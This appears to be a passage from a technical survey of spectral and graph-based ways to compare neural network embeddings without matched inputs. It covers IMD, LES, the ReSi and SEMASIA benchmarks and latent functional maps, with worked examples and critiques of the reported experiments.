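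The weight was designed for smooth surfaces, where the heat trace grows without limit as t approaches 0, roughly as t^(−d/2) in d dimensions. The weight must shrink fast enough to cancel this growth. This is unnecessary for a graph, whose heat trace never exceeds N. Reducing the weight at long times is a separate choice. Mémoli's earlier version, in *Spectral Gromov-Wasserstein Distances for Shape Matching*, used exp(−a/t) for some positive a, which stays close to 1 at long times, so coarse structure would contribute to the distance. *On Nonrigid Shape Similarity and Correspondence* (Shtern and Kimmel, 2018) reviews an older distance by Kasue and Kumura that used exp(−(t + 1/t)).

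Changing the sample size also changes the scale, because IMD does not correct the eigenvalues for the neighbourhood radius. With more items the neighbourhoods shrink, so the same t = 1 covers a smaller patch of the surface.

Raw IMD values are hard to interpret. For a given number of items, IMD has an upper limit because the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2 and average 1, although the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes it as unbounded. With 10,000 items, the formula cannot give more than about 42. Tsitsulin and colleagues report values of 57.74 and 118.14 between sets of 10,000 images, so their published figures must be on a different scale from the formula.

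### Languages and image classifiers

Tsitsulin and colleagues trained word vectors on the Wikipedias of 16 languages and computed IMD for every pair, without a dictionary or shared vocabulary. Related languages, such as those in the Slavic, Semitic and Romance groups, tended to be close. Two standard measures for image generators, FID and KID, did not show these groups, which is unsurprising because both compare coordinates directly.

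The evidence for the grouping is a heat map of distances, with no score for how well it matches the language families. Related languages may also have Wikipedias of similar size or style, and the amount of training text strongly affects the shape of word vectors. Another experiment in the paper shows that IMD responds to differences in training. Among sets of English vectors trained on the same text with 4 to 512 dimensions, IMD was lower between sets with similar numbers of dimensions.

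For images, they trained ten copies of VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier, from different random starting points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, datasets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They then measured the distance from each layer to the last layer. This distance began to fall steadily only after the first four convolutional blocks, and its value at each layer varied little between the ten copies.

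Tsitsulin and colleagues also tracked VGG-16's last layer during training. As expected, it moved closer to the last layer of a fully trained VGG-16. It also moved closer to the last layer of a trained ResNet-20, which has a different design, about one-fiftieth as many parameters, and a last layer of 64 dimensions instead of 512. They concluded that the two designs have similar final structures.

A simpler explanation is that a classifier learns to gather the images of each class into a cluster. The paper's picture of a CIFAR-10 neighbour graph shows clusters that match the ten classes. Any two good classifiers for ten equally common classes will therefore have graphs with ten dense groups. If one network learned to sort the images into ten arbitrary groups of the same size, its graph could have much the same heat trace. The result shows that the clouds became similar in shape, but the two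 networks' accuracy is better evidence that they group the same images together.

### Dividing by a random graph's heat trace

NetLSD divided heat traces by N, the heat trace of a graph with no edges, which corrects for size but not for the number of neighbours. To make heat traces easier to interpret, Tsitsulin and colleagues instead divide them by the heat trace expected from a random graph whose edges do not depend on position. A value near 1 then means that the data look random at that time scale, and a higher value means that heat stays near its starting point for longer.

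They approximate the random graph's eigenvalues as evenly spaced between 1 − 2/√k and 1 + 2/√k, or 0.11 to 1.89 for k = 5. This spreads the eigenvalues too widely, with a variance of 4/(3k) instead of about 1/k. The effect at t = 1 is only about 3 percent, but that is as large as the difference between the random graph and the isolated groups of six, so a small departure from 1 means little.

The normalised curves were most informative at long times. At t = 10, photographs of celebrities' faces differed most from the random graph. At longer times, the slope reflected the approximate number of clusters. CIFAR-100 was close to CIFAR-10 at these longer times, despite having ten times as many classes, because the network that produced the embeddings did not separate the 100 classes well. The weight in IMD nearly removes these long time scales, so two datasets can have a small IMD even when their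 normalised curves clearly differ.

### Computing LES

LES starts from a different graph, in which every pair of items has an edge.

1. Give each pair the affinity exp(−distance²/σ²), where σ² is twice the median squared distance.
2. Divide each affinity by the row sums of its two items, to reduce the effect of uneven density.
3. Normalise the result by its new row sums, in the same symmetric way as for the normalised Laplacian. This gives the diffusion operator W.
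4. Estimate the K largest eigenvalues w₁, w₂, …, w_K of W, with K set to 200 or 500.
5. Add a small constant γ, between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵, to each eigenvalue and take the logarithm.

The squared distance is then

LES² = Σ (log(wᵢ + γ) − log(vᵢ + γ))²,

where vᵢ are the second dataset's eigenvalues.

Joining every pair ensures that W has no negative eigenvalues, whose logarithms would be undefined. The corresponding matrix for a neighbour graph, I − L, often has negative eigenvalues. For the ring of four items, its smallest eigenvalue is 1 − 2 = −1.

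With this wide bandwidth, two items at the median distance have an affinity of exp(−1/2), or 0.61, so every item has strong links across much of the cloud. The theory that relates W to heat flow on a surface requires σ to shrink towards 0. But at the published setting, LES depends on straight-line distances through the surrounding space, so rolling up a flat sheet of points would change it even if no item's nearest neighbours changed.

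### The log-Euclidean metric

LES is a lower bound on the log-Euclidean metric, a distance between symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues are all positive. The logarithm of such a matrix keeps its eigenvectors and replaces each eigenvalue with its logarithm. The metric is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the entries of the two matrices' logarithms. Researchers had used the metric for brain imaging and image classification, where it often worked better than comparing the original entries.

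Computing the metric requires knowing which items correspond. LES avoids this by comparing only sorted eigenvalues. By the Hoffman–Wielandt inequality, the sum of squared differences between the sorted eigenvalues of the two logarithms is never larger than the squared metric. LES uses the first K terms of this sum, with γ added to the original matrices' eigenvalues before taking logarithms. If two models place the four items on rectangles twice as long as they are wide but pair the items differently, the log-Euclidean metric is 3.9 and LES is 0.

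### What the logarithm changes

Now suppose both models pair cat with dog and car with bus, but the rectangle's length is twice its width in one model and three times its width in the other. With σ set as above and γ left out, W has an eigenvalue of 1 for the constant pattern and three other eigenvalues.

| What the pattern separates | Eigenvalue, 2:1 | Eigenvalue, 3:1 | Difference | Difference of logarithms |
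|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals from vehicles | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat from dog, car from bus | 0.062 | 0.028 | 0.035 | 0.81 |
| Every item from both neighbours | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.81 |

Plain differences give the finest pattern about a quarter of the weight of the one above it. Taking logarithms gives the two patterns equal weight, and LES is 1.15.

In general, −log w approximates an eigenvalue of the surface's own Laplacian, up to a constant factor. LES therefore compares these eigenvalues directly, whereas a heat trace compares their exponentials. The logarithm gives more weight to finer patterns, which have larger eigenvalues. For example, the pairs 1 and 1.1, and 15 and 16.5, each differ by 10 percent. They contribute 0.01 and 2.25 to the sum of squares in LES, but about 0.035 and 0.0000002 to the gap between heat traces at t = 1.

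Mémoli had warned against using plain differences between these eigenvalues because large eigenvalues dominate the sum. By Weyl's law, the eigenvalues grow without limit, so using the whole spectrum can make the distance between two surfaces infinite. LES avoids this by keeping only K terms and adding γ inside each logarithm, so with γ = 10⁻⁸ no logarithm can fall below −18.4. But the choices of K and γ partly determine which patterns count most.

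### LES against IMD on shapes and cells

Shnitzer and colleagues first compared the two distances on artificial data, using 3,000 points from each of two two-dimensional and two three-dimensional doughnut-shaped surfaces. In one surface of each kind, they shrank the smallest radius by a factor c. As c falls, the shrunken three-dimensional surface should approach the ordinary two-dimensional one, and the other distances they tracked should grow. LES followed this pattern. IMD mainly reflected the difference in dimension and was insensitive to small changes in radius.

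They put the eigenvalues of W into the IMD formula, and this version followed the expected pattern too. Part of the advantage of LES therefore comes from its graph and eigenvalue estimates, not from the logarithm. LES still distinguished a change of dimension from a change of radius over a wider range of c.

The second test used gene activity in about 250,000 mouse cells, measured at 39 times over 18 days as they developed from a stem-cell-like state. Sequencing destroys a cell, so cells can't be matched across times. Shnitzer and colleagues treated each time as a separate dataset and tested whether the distances recovered the order of the times. The correlation with time was 0.79 for LES and 0.28 for IMD, according to their conference poster. When they used a different random subset of genes at each time, so that the numbers of dimensions differed, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.27.

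This task suits a spectral distance because the question is how the make-up of a population changes, not where a particular cell is. However, the comparison may put IMD at a disadvantage, because the groups contained between 2,000 and 12,000 cells and a heat trace grows with the number of items, N, unless it is divided by N.

### Predicting accuracy on new tasks

The third test concerned few-shot learning, in which a network learns new classes from a handful of labelled examples. Shnitzer and colleagues trained a classifier called MetaOptNet on two CIFAR-100 benchmarks, FC100, which keeps the training and test classes dissimilar, and CIFAR-FS, which divides the classes at random. They built 18 new tasks, each with five classes, and measured the average distance from each task's embeddings to those of ten training tasks. A useful distance should be larger for tasks on which the network does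 worse, so its correlation with accuracy should be near −1. The table shows the results with one labelled example per class, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Distance | Correlation, FC100 | Correlation, CIFAR-FS | Seconds per task, FC100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LES | −0.934 | −0.671 | 23 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein | −0.919 | −0.677 | 1,569 |
| Geometry Score | −0.735 | −0.384 | 96 |
| IMD | −0.184 | −0.151 | 17 |
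| Optimal transport | 0.739 | 0.453 | 29 |

Gromov–Wasserstein here is the ordinary version, which searches for a matching that preserves distances between points. It did about as well as LES but took nearly 70 times as long. The Geometry Score compares the numbers of holes in the two clouds. Optimal transport measures how much movement it takes to turn one cloud into the other, and its correlations had the wrong sign.

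The 18 tasks were designed to range from five training classes to five test classes. Accuracy was above 90 percent on training classes and averaged 38 percent on FC100 test tasks, so any measure that separates familiar from unfamiliar classes will correlate strongly with accuracy. Shnitzer and colleagues suggest that LES separates them by detecting clusters. They compared a training task with five clear clusters to two new tasks. LES was 188.6 for the new task without clear clusters, where accuracy was 66.2 percent. For the other, which had clear clusters and an accuracy of 96.0 percent, the paper gives an LES of 3.5 in one place and 0.5 in another. IMD ranked the two new tasks the wrong way round, at 3.5 for the one without clear clusters and 12.6 for the one with them.

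If this explanation is right, LES predicted accuracy because it measured how cleanly the new embeddings divide into five groups. A clustering measure computed from the new task alone might have worked as well. The paper does not test one, so the strong correlation is weak evidence that comparing two spectra was necessary.

### Matching hidden layers

In an appendix to the LES paper, Shnitzer and colleagues tested the distance on the hidden layers of neural networks. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. For each layer, they found the closest layer in each of the other copies and checked whether it was at the same depth. Random guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time.

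| Measure | Same images for every network | Different subsets of images |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97.3% | not possible |
| LES | 96% | 95.8% |
| IMD | 85.2% | 81% |

LES performs nearly as well as CKA without using information about which embeddings belong to the same image. But each subset in the last column contained at least 7,000 of the same 10,000 test images, so any two subsets shared at least 4,000. The column therefore shows that LES works without a known image order, but not that it works on unrelated sets of images.

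The result is also limited, because LES can identify a layer's depth even if two networks arrange the individual images differently. Layers at different depths of one design differ in size and in how far they have separated the classes, which gives each depth a recognisable shape. Shnitzer and colleagues call the experiments a sanity check, and they did not match layers between different designs.

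### Later work

The evidence for both distances comes from networks that are small by current standards, mainly word vectors and classifiers for small images. IMD is now included in *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark that tests similarity measures on many models. For LES, *Generalized infinite dimensional Alpha-Procrustes based geometries* (2025) proposes regularising the eigenvalues differently to make the distance converge better as datasets grow.

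Other recent work also compares geometry but uses known inputs. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) uses a positive-definite matrix to describe how a network stretches the space around an input, and compares two networks with a new distance between such matrices.

In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) apply diffusion to CKA. They turn each model's centred table of similarities, C, into the transition probabilities of a random walk, P = J + αC, where every entry of J is 1/N and α is small enough that no probability is negative. They run the walk for t steps and compute CKA from the resulting tables. Because J and C multiply to 0, Pᵗ = J + αᵗCᵗ, and centring removes J. The measure is therefore CKA with every eigenvalue of C raised to the power t. At t = 1 it is ordinary CKA, and as t grows the leading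 eigenvectors dominate.

As in a heat trace, a longer diffusion time gives more weight to coarse structure. But Khandait and Gerken compare the tables entry by entry over the same items, so two models that pair cat, dog, car and bus differently no longer look identical. Their diffusion-based measures, including versions that combine several network layers, gave the best results so far in several of the benchmark's language and vision tests.

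## Tests over many models: ReSi and SEMASIA

Tsitsulin et al. and Shnitzer et al. each tested their own distance in experiments of their own design. Two later studies cover many more models. *ReSi*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, compares 24 similarity measures, including IMD, on networks whose differences the researchers knew in advance. *SEMASIA* collects embeddings from 1,697 image models and tests whether summaries of their neighbour graphs, including one Laplacian eigenvalue, help predict a model's type of architecture.

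### How ReSi decides which networks are similar

Nobody knows the true similarity of two networks' embeddings, so *ReSi* uses six tests based on other evidence of which networks a good measure should rate as similar.

| Test | How the embeddings differ | What a good measure should show |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Ten networks with different random seeds | Lower similarity when accuracies differ more |
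| Outputs | The same ten networks | Lower similarity when predictions on individual inputs differ more |
| Random labels | Groups of five networks, trained with different shares of random labels | Higher similarity within a group than between groups |
| Shortcuts | Groups of five, trained with clues that reveal the label more or less often | The same |
| Augmentation | Groups of five, trained on inputs altered to different degrees | The same |
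| Layers | Different layers of one network | Lower similarity when layers are further apart |

In the shortcut test for images, the clue is a small coloured dot, with one colour for each class. If the dot always matches the class during training, a network can learn to classify by the dot and ignore the object. ReSi then takes the embeddings from test images with dots of random colours. For the random-label, shortcut and augmentation tests, it also dropped groups whose accuracies were not clearly separate.

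The tests cover 14 architectures and seven datasets. Four of the architectures are graph neural networks, which classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. Three are language models (BERT, ALBERT and SmolLM2), and seven are image classifiers. Each comparison is between embeddings of the same inputs from models with the same architecture.

The accuracy, output and layer tests use a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. The other three tests rank all pairs of networks by similarity and measure how well this places same-group pairs above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1. With three groups of five networks, 30 of the 105 pairs are in the same group, so a random ranking scores about 0.29. With two groups, it scores about 0.44.

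### IMD's results

The next table compares IMD with three measures that use the correspondence between inputs. Procrustes centres and rescales both clouds, rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the distance that remains. Neighbour overlap lists each input's ten nearest neighbours in each network, then divides the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on at least one. The figures are averages calculated from the results in *ReSi*, except that the last image rows for augmentation and layers show results for a single network, ResNet-18.

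| Test | Models | IMD | CKA | Procrustes | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Outputs | All | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Random labels | Graph | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Random labels | Language | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Random labels | Image (CIFAR-100) | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Shortcuts | Graph | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
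| Shortcuts | Language | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Shortcuts | Image (ImageNet-100) | 0.59 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Augmentation | Graph | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Augmentation | Language | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Augmentation | Image (ResNet-18) | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Layers | Graph | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Layers | Language | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Layers | Image (ResNet-18) | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

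IMD's best results are in detecting random labels. For graph networks, it has the fourth-highest average of the 24 measures. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it scores at least 0.99 for five of the seven image classifiers. It also orders the layers of graph networks better than CKA or Procrustes.

It does badly at detecting differences in outputs. Its correlation is statistically significant in only six of the 30 combinations of dataset and architecture, and in three of those it has the wrong sign. Neighbour overlap has a significant correlation with the right sign in 18. These tests overstate significance, because the 45 pairs in each combination come from only ten networks and are not independent. None of the four measures tracks differences in accuracy well, perhaps because networks that differ only in their seeds usually have similar accuracy.

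No measure is best for every type of model. Across all six tests, CKA ranks first for language models but eighth for image models and 11th for graph models. *ReSi* recommends neighbour-based measures for graph networks, CKA or a related measure called distance correlation for language models, and neighbour overlap for image models. It also found that topological measures, which include IMD, generally did worse than measures based on alignment, pairwise similarities or neighbours.

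IMD was also slow. Two of the six language results for the layer test are missing because the calculation took too long, so the table's averages for that row use the other four. The researchers approximated the heat trace with 8,000 steps and five repetitions, which may have slowed it down. But IMD was the fastest of five distances in Shnitzer and colleagues' experiments on much smaller sets. In principle, it should suit large collections of models, because each set of embeddings needs only one heat trace, however many other sets it is compared with.

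### Whether the missing correspondence explains the failures

The shortcut test on images provides the clearest evidence that ignoring correspondence makes the comparison worse. A network that relies on the dots should group the test images by dot colour, while one that ignores the dots should group the same images by object. Both networks could form about 100 clusters of similar size. Their neighbour graphs would then have similar heat traces, even though most images would have different neighbours in the two graphs.

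The other measures fit this explanation. Four of the 24 measures give the same score if we shuffle one network's embeddings. They are IMD and three simple statistics that compare the length of the average embedding, how closely the embeddings point in the average direction, and how evenly they spread out. On ImageNet-100, these four average between 0.38 and 0.61 in the shortcut test. Of the 20 measures that use the correspondence, 18 average more than 0.8.

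Representation Topology Divergence (RTD) is an especially informative comparison because it is the only topological measure in the benchmark besides IMD. It compares how separate groups of points merge as the distance allowed for an edge grows, but it uses a combined graph of both networks' embeddings, which requires matched inputs. RTD averages 0.94 in this test, against 0.59 for IMD. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to matched inputs alone.

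The random-label test is easier for a measure of shape. A network that has learned real classes should put unseen images in clear clusters, while one that has memorised random labels is less likely to. This difference can be seen without knowing which image is which. Networks trained with different seeds produce clouds of much the same shape but make different predictions on particular inputs, which may be why IMD barely tracks output differences.

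But ignoring correspondence does not explain IMD's results for the layers of language models. The statistic for how closely the embeddings point in the average direction also ignores correspondence, yet its correlation averages 0.88 in the four cases where IMD has a result. RTD uses correspondence and averages only 0.42. A measure can therefore detect differences between the layers without matching items, and IMD misses much of this difference. One possible reason is that IMD weights short diffusion times heavily, but the benchmark includes no version with another weighting.

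### SEMASIA's neighbour graphs

*SEMASIA* takes its models from timm, a public library of pretrained image models. It runs each model on eight image datasets and saves the embeddings from just before the final classification stage. For the graph analysis, it uses the CIFAR-10 embeddings and joins each image to its ten nearest neighbours.

They sorted the models into five families: convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image; vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate the patches to one another; hybrids of the two; hierarchical transformers, which work at several resolutions; and MetaFormers, which keep a transformer's general layout but can mix information between patches in other ways.

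Five quantities summarise each graph. The Laplacian eigengap is the difference between the two smallest eigenvalues. It equals λ₂ and is small for weakly connected graphs. The other four are the average length of loops, the frequency of four-image loops, the diameter (the largest shortest-path distance between any two connected images) and the Wiener index (the sum of the shortest-path distances between all pairs).

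Plots of the five quantities show differences between the families and a wide spread within each. Convolutional networks tend to have more compact but more weakly connected graphs than transformers, while hybrids and hierarchical transformers are often in between. A graph can be both compact and weakly connected if every image is only a few steps from every other but few edges cross between its main groups.

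The researchers then fitted a multinomial logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a model belongs to each family. They also included the embedding dimension and the number of parameters, because large and small models can have different graphs. To test each quantity, they removed it, refitted the regression and measured how much worse the fit became using the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the fall in log-likelihood.

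| Quantity removed | Likelihood-ratio statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding dimension | 951.78 | 1.0 × 10⁻²⁰⁴ |
| Number of parameters | 455.78 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹⁷ |
| Laplacian eigengap | 121.08 | 3.1 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Four-item loops | 68.04 | 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Density | 56.77 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Loop length | 22.36 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Diameter | 21.53 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The table has "density" where the description of the method has the Wiener index, and the paper does not explain the change.

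The eigengap adds more than any other graph summary. With five families, an uninformative quantity would have a statistic of about 4, so the eigengap's 121.08 is very unlikely to be chance if the models are independent. But the improvement for a typical model is small. If the regression used all 1,697 models, adding the eigengap raised the probability that the regression gave to a model's true family by about 4 percent on average (half of 121.08, divided by 1,697, is 0.036), for example from 0.50 to 0.52. The same calculation for embedding dimension gives 32 percent, or from 0.50 to 0.66.

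The p-values probably overstate the evidence, because many timm models are closely related. For example, the collection includes a vision transformer trained on a large version of ImageNet and the same model after further training on a smaller version. Model families can also differ in their training data and objectives, which the regression does not control for, so the eigengap could reflect how the models were trained as well as their architecture.

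A different part of *SEMASIA* handles this problem better by comparing pairs of models from the same architecture family that differ in one respect, such as size or training data. But the 14 measures it uses, such as the spread of the embeddings, their covariance spectrum and classification accuracy, do not include the eigengap, so this part gives no evidence of how the eigengap responds to a controlled change in training.

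### Telling families apart and comparing relations

Even if the eigengap predicted a model's family perfectly, that would not show that models in the same family represent images alike, or that models in different families represent them differently. On the ring of four items, for example, a classifier that uses only λ₂ would separate two models that pair the items the same way but differ in the weight of their weak edges, and would confuse two models that have the same weights but pair the items differently.

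To find out whether two models group the same images together, we need to follow individual images from one model to the other. *SEMASIA* does this in a small example with two vision transformers, one trained on the standard version of ImageNet and the other on a larger version. It clusters the CIFAR-10 images separately for each model, then pairs the clusters that share the most images. Four of the five pairs make sense, such as animals with animals. The fifth is a mismatch that a single eigenvalue could not have revealed. It pairs a cluster of mostly aircraft and ships with a cluster of small animals, because the second model spread the vehicles over several clusters.

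### Comparisons missing from both studies

Neither study compares an image model with a language model. *ReSi* includes both types but tests them separately, and *SEMASIA* contains only image models. Both papers suggest cross-modal comparison as future work.

*ReSi* also always gives every measure matched inputs. This makes it a good test of what IMD loses by ignoring the correspondence, but it doesn't cover the case where IMD would be most useful, when the correspondence is unknown. Its 24 measures include neither LES nor a direct distance between the lowest Laplacian eigenvalues, such as Sarkar's δ. Those distances weight the spectrum differently from IMD, so IMD's scores are only indirect evidence of how well they would do.

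## Comparing eigenvectors as well: latent functional maps

An eigenvector of a graph Laplacian has a value for every item, so it shows how the items are grouped, which its eigenvalue does not. If two models represent the same items, we can compare their eigenvectors item by item and collect the results in a small matrix called a functional map. Maks Ovsjanikov and colleagues introduced functional maps in 2012 to match three-dimensional shapes, and Fumero and colleagues adapted them to neural networks in 2024.

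### The matrix C

Let u₁, u₂, … be the unit-length eigenvectors of the first model's Laplacian, in order of eigenvalue, and v₁, v₂, … those of the second model's. Number the modes from the smoothest, so that u₁ and v₁ are the roughly constant patterns with eigenvalue 0. If both models list the items in the same order, the functional map C has the entries

Cᵢⱼ = vᵢ · uⱼ.

Column j of C contains the coefficients for building the first model's j-th pattern out of the second model's patterns. If the items are in different orders for the two models, a permutation matrix P first puts them in the same order, and the entry becomes vᵢ · (Puⱼ).

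C is a compressed form of the correspondence. With 1,000 items, P has a million entries, while a C that relates 50 eigenvectors from each model has 2,500. *Denoising Functional Maps* (2025), which matches three-dimensional shapes, works with C because P is too large to process efficiently.

Suppose the pairing is an isometry, meaning it preserves every distance. The two neighbour graphs are then identical after reordering, so the second Laplacian is PLPᵀ, and Puⱼ is one of its eigenvectors, with the same eigenvalue as uⱼ. If all the eigenvalues are distinct, Puⱼ must be vⱼ or −vⱼ, since these are the only unit-length eigenvectors with that eigenvalue. C is therefore a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are each 1 or −1. The signs are arbitrary because multiplying an eigenvector by −1 gives another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue.

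If several eigenvalues are equal, C can instead have a block of non-zero entries for that group. As long as the cut-off at 50 doesn't split such a group, C is still orthogonal, meaning that its columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

An orthogonal C does not imply that the two models agree. If we keep all N eigenvectors of each model, C is orthogonal for any two models and any one-to-one pairing, because it only converts one set of perpendicular axes into another. To find out whether the models agree, we have to look at where the large entries of C are.

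### The four items again

The two models of cat, dog, car and bus that have identical spectra but pair the items differently have this functional map:

| | First model, mode 1 (λ = 0) | Mode 2 (0.18) | Mode 3 (1.82) | Mode 4 (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model, mode 1 (λ = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mode 2 (0.18) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mode 3 (1.82) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mode 4 (2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

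C swaps the second and fourth modes, which means that the pattern separating animals from vehicles is the coarsest division in the first model but the finest in the second.

We can measure how serious such a swap is by weighting each entry of C by the difference between the eigenvalues it connects:

Σ (μᵢ − λⱼ)² Cᵢⱼ²,

where λⱼ are the first model's eigenvalues and μᵢ the second's. This is called the commutativity error, because it is 0 exactly when applying C and then the second Laplacian gives the same result as applying the first Laplacian and then C. Here it is 2 × 1.82², or 6.6. That equals the squared difference between the two Laplacians calculated earlier, as it always does when C includes all the eigenvectors.

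### Fitting a map from a few known pairs

If we know the whole correspondence, we can calculate C directly. Fumero and colleagues designed their method, latent functional maps, for cases where we know only part of it.

1. Run a few thousand items through both models and build a neighbour graph for each. Most of their experiments measure distance by angle and join each item to 300 neighbours. Keep the first 50 eigenvectors of each normalised Laplacian.
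2. Choose descriptors, which are values attached to the items that should agree on matching items. For example, if an item is an anchor, every other item's distance from it along the graph is a descriptor. A class label gives a descriptor that is 1 on the class and 0 elsewhere.
3. Express each descriptor in terms of the eigenvectors, which gives a list of coefficients a for the first model and b for the second. Find the C that minimises the sum of ‖Ca − b‖² over all the descriptors, plus a multiple of the commutativity error and a similar penalty based on the descriptors.
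4. Turn C into a pairing of individual items by finding nearest neighbours in the coordinates that the eigenvectors provide. Calculate a slightly larger C from this pairing, and repeat.

For 3,000 items, computing the eigenvectors and the map took at most two minutes on a consumer graphics card. The graphs are much denser than Sarkar's, which used 15 neighbours. Fumero and colleagues based their number of neighbours on Calder and García Trillos's bounds, but this connects each item to at least a tenth of the sample.

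Five anchors supply 250 equations, 50 each, but C has 2,500 unknown entries, so the penalties have to determine the rest. The commutativity penalty is small for entries that connect similar eigenvalues and large for the others, so the method favours maps that match coarse patterns with coarse ones and fine patterns with fine ones. This is a good guess for similar models but a bad one for models that organise the items differently. Sarkar blames the failure of the isometry assumption for the poor performance of a functional map between a vision model and a language model.

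The method can also run without known pairs by using the heat kernel signature, which is how much of the heat placed on an item remains there after diffusing for various times. This descriptor can't distinguish the four items, because each has one strong and one weak link and so loses heat at the same rate. A diagonal C then fits perfectly, while the true C has a commutativity error of 6.6. Using the identity matrix as C would match the first model's dog to the second model's car.

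Fumero and colleagues compared descriptors on two autoencoders trained on handwritten digits from different random starting points. Distances to ten anchors worked best, ahead of both class labels and heat-based descriptors. They say using the method without any anchors needs more research.

### The similarity score

Fumero and colleagues also turn C into a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − ‖off(CᵀC)‖² / ‖CᵀC‖²,

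where off(CᵀC) is the matrix CᵀC with its diagonal set to 0 and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. An isometry makes CᵀC the identity matrix, so the score is 1.

However, a score of 1 doesn't imply an isometry. For the two models of the four items, CᵀC is also the identity, and the score is 1 although C swaps the coarsest division with the finest. If we keep only the first two modes, C has a single non-zero entry, for the constant pattern, and the score is still 1 even though the models' second modes are orthogonal.

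Unrelated models can also score highly. Suppose two models of 3,000 items have unrelated eigenvectors apart from the constant pattern, and we calculate C for 50 modes from the known pairing. The constant patterns give an entry of 1, while the entries relating the other modes are typically about 0.02 in size. The one large entry raises the score to about 0.99, and leaving out the constant pattern lowers it to about 0.5. Published scores come from a fitted and refined C, so unrelated models may score differently there, but we need to know what they would score to judge how good a published score is.

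The 2024 paper calls the score a proper distance, but its proof assumes that C includes all the eigenvectors. In that case C is always orthogonal and every pair of models scores 1. Maiorca, one of the paper's authors, omits this claim from the chapter on functional maps in a thesis defended in January 2026. The commutativity error and the share of C on its diagonal would both reveal the swapped modes, and Sarkar reports versions of both alongside a measure of orthogonality.

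### Layers and shifted classes

Fumero and colleagues evaluated the score with a layer-matching test like Shnitzer and colleagues', using ten copies of a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the score with CKA and with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the combinations of coordinates in two sets of embeddings that correlate most strongly. The functional map score gave results similar to CKA's but identified the right layer slightly more often.

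This is weak evidence that matching individual items across representations helps, because LES did almost as well as CKA in Shnitzer and colleagues' test without matching them.

A second test used a known weakness of CKA. Fumero and colleagues took the embeddings that feed a CIFAR-10 classifier's final stage, found a flat boundary between one class and the rest, and moved that class directly away from the boundary. A linear classifier can separate the class as well as before, but CKA between the original and altered embeddings falls steadily as the class moves further. The functional map score falls at first and then levels off, at about 0.78 according to Maiorca's thesis.

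A neighbour graph should produce this kind of plateau, since moving a cluster changes the graph only while it changes which items are neighbours. The map also shows where the change occurred. The leading eigenvector of CᵀC measures the distortion at each item, and the distortion was concentrated on the class that had moved.

Fumero and colleagues also rotated embeddings of handwritten digits and added increasing amounts of noise. Without noise, C was diagonal. As the noise grew, the diagonal faded, and the score and the accuracy of matching items with the map fell together.

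### Retrieval with five anchors

The most impressive results come from finding matching items. Fumero and colleagues used two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, with 20,000 words in common. They built the graphs from 2,000 of these words and tested retrieval on the other 18,000. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct word always comes first.

| Anchors | Rotation fitted to the anchors | Similarities to the anchors as coordinates | Functional map, then rotation |
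|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Word vectors like these usually have 300 dimensions, so five pairs leave a rotation almost completely undetermined. The functional map extends the five pairs to a pairing of all 2,000 words in the graphs, which is enough to fit the rotation accurately. With five pairs, the results improved sharply when the map used 25 eigenvectors, and they then matched the results of a map calculated from the true pairing.

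The two models' graphs contained the same 2,000 words, so every word had a counterpart, although the method received only five of the pairs. Fumero et al. and Maiorca both say that the method assumes this full correspondence and is not adapted to sets that only partly overlap.

The gains were much smaller on the harder task of matching bird photographs across pretrained image models. With five anchors, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.05 with the functional map and 0.00 without it. With 50 anchors, it was 0.24 with the map and 0.06 without, and with 250 anchors, 0.34 and 0.33. Two sets of word vectors for one language are probably much closer to isometric than the representations of two image models trained differently.

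### Stitching and the 2026 thesis

Stitching connects one model's encoder to a classifier trained on another model's embeddings. Fumero and colleagues did this with four pretrained image encoders: three vision transformers trained for classification and the self-supervised model DINOv2. In their 2024 paper, they concluded that functional maps are highly effective with up to 50 anchors.

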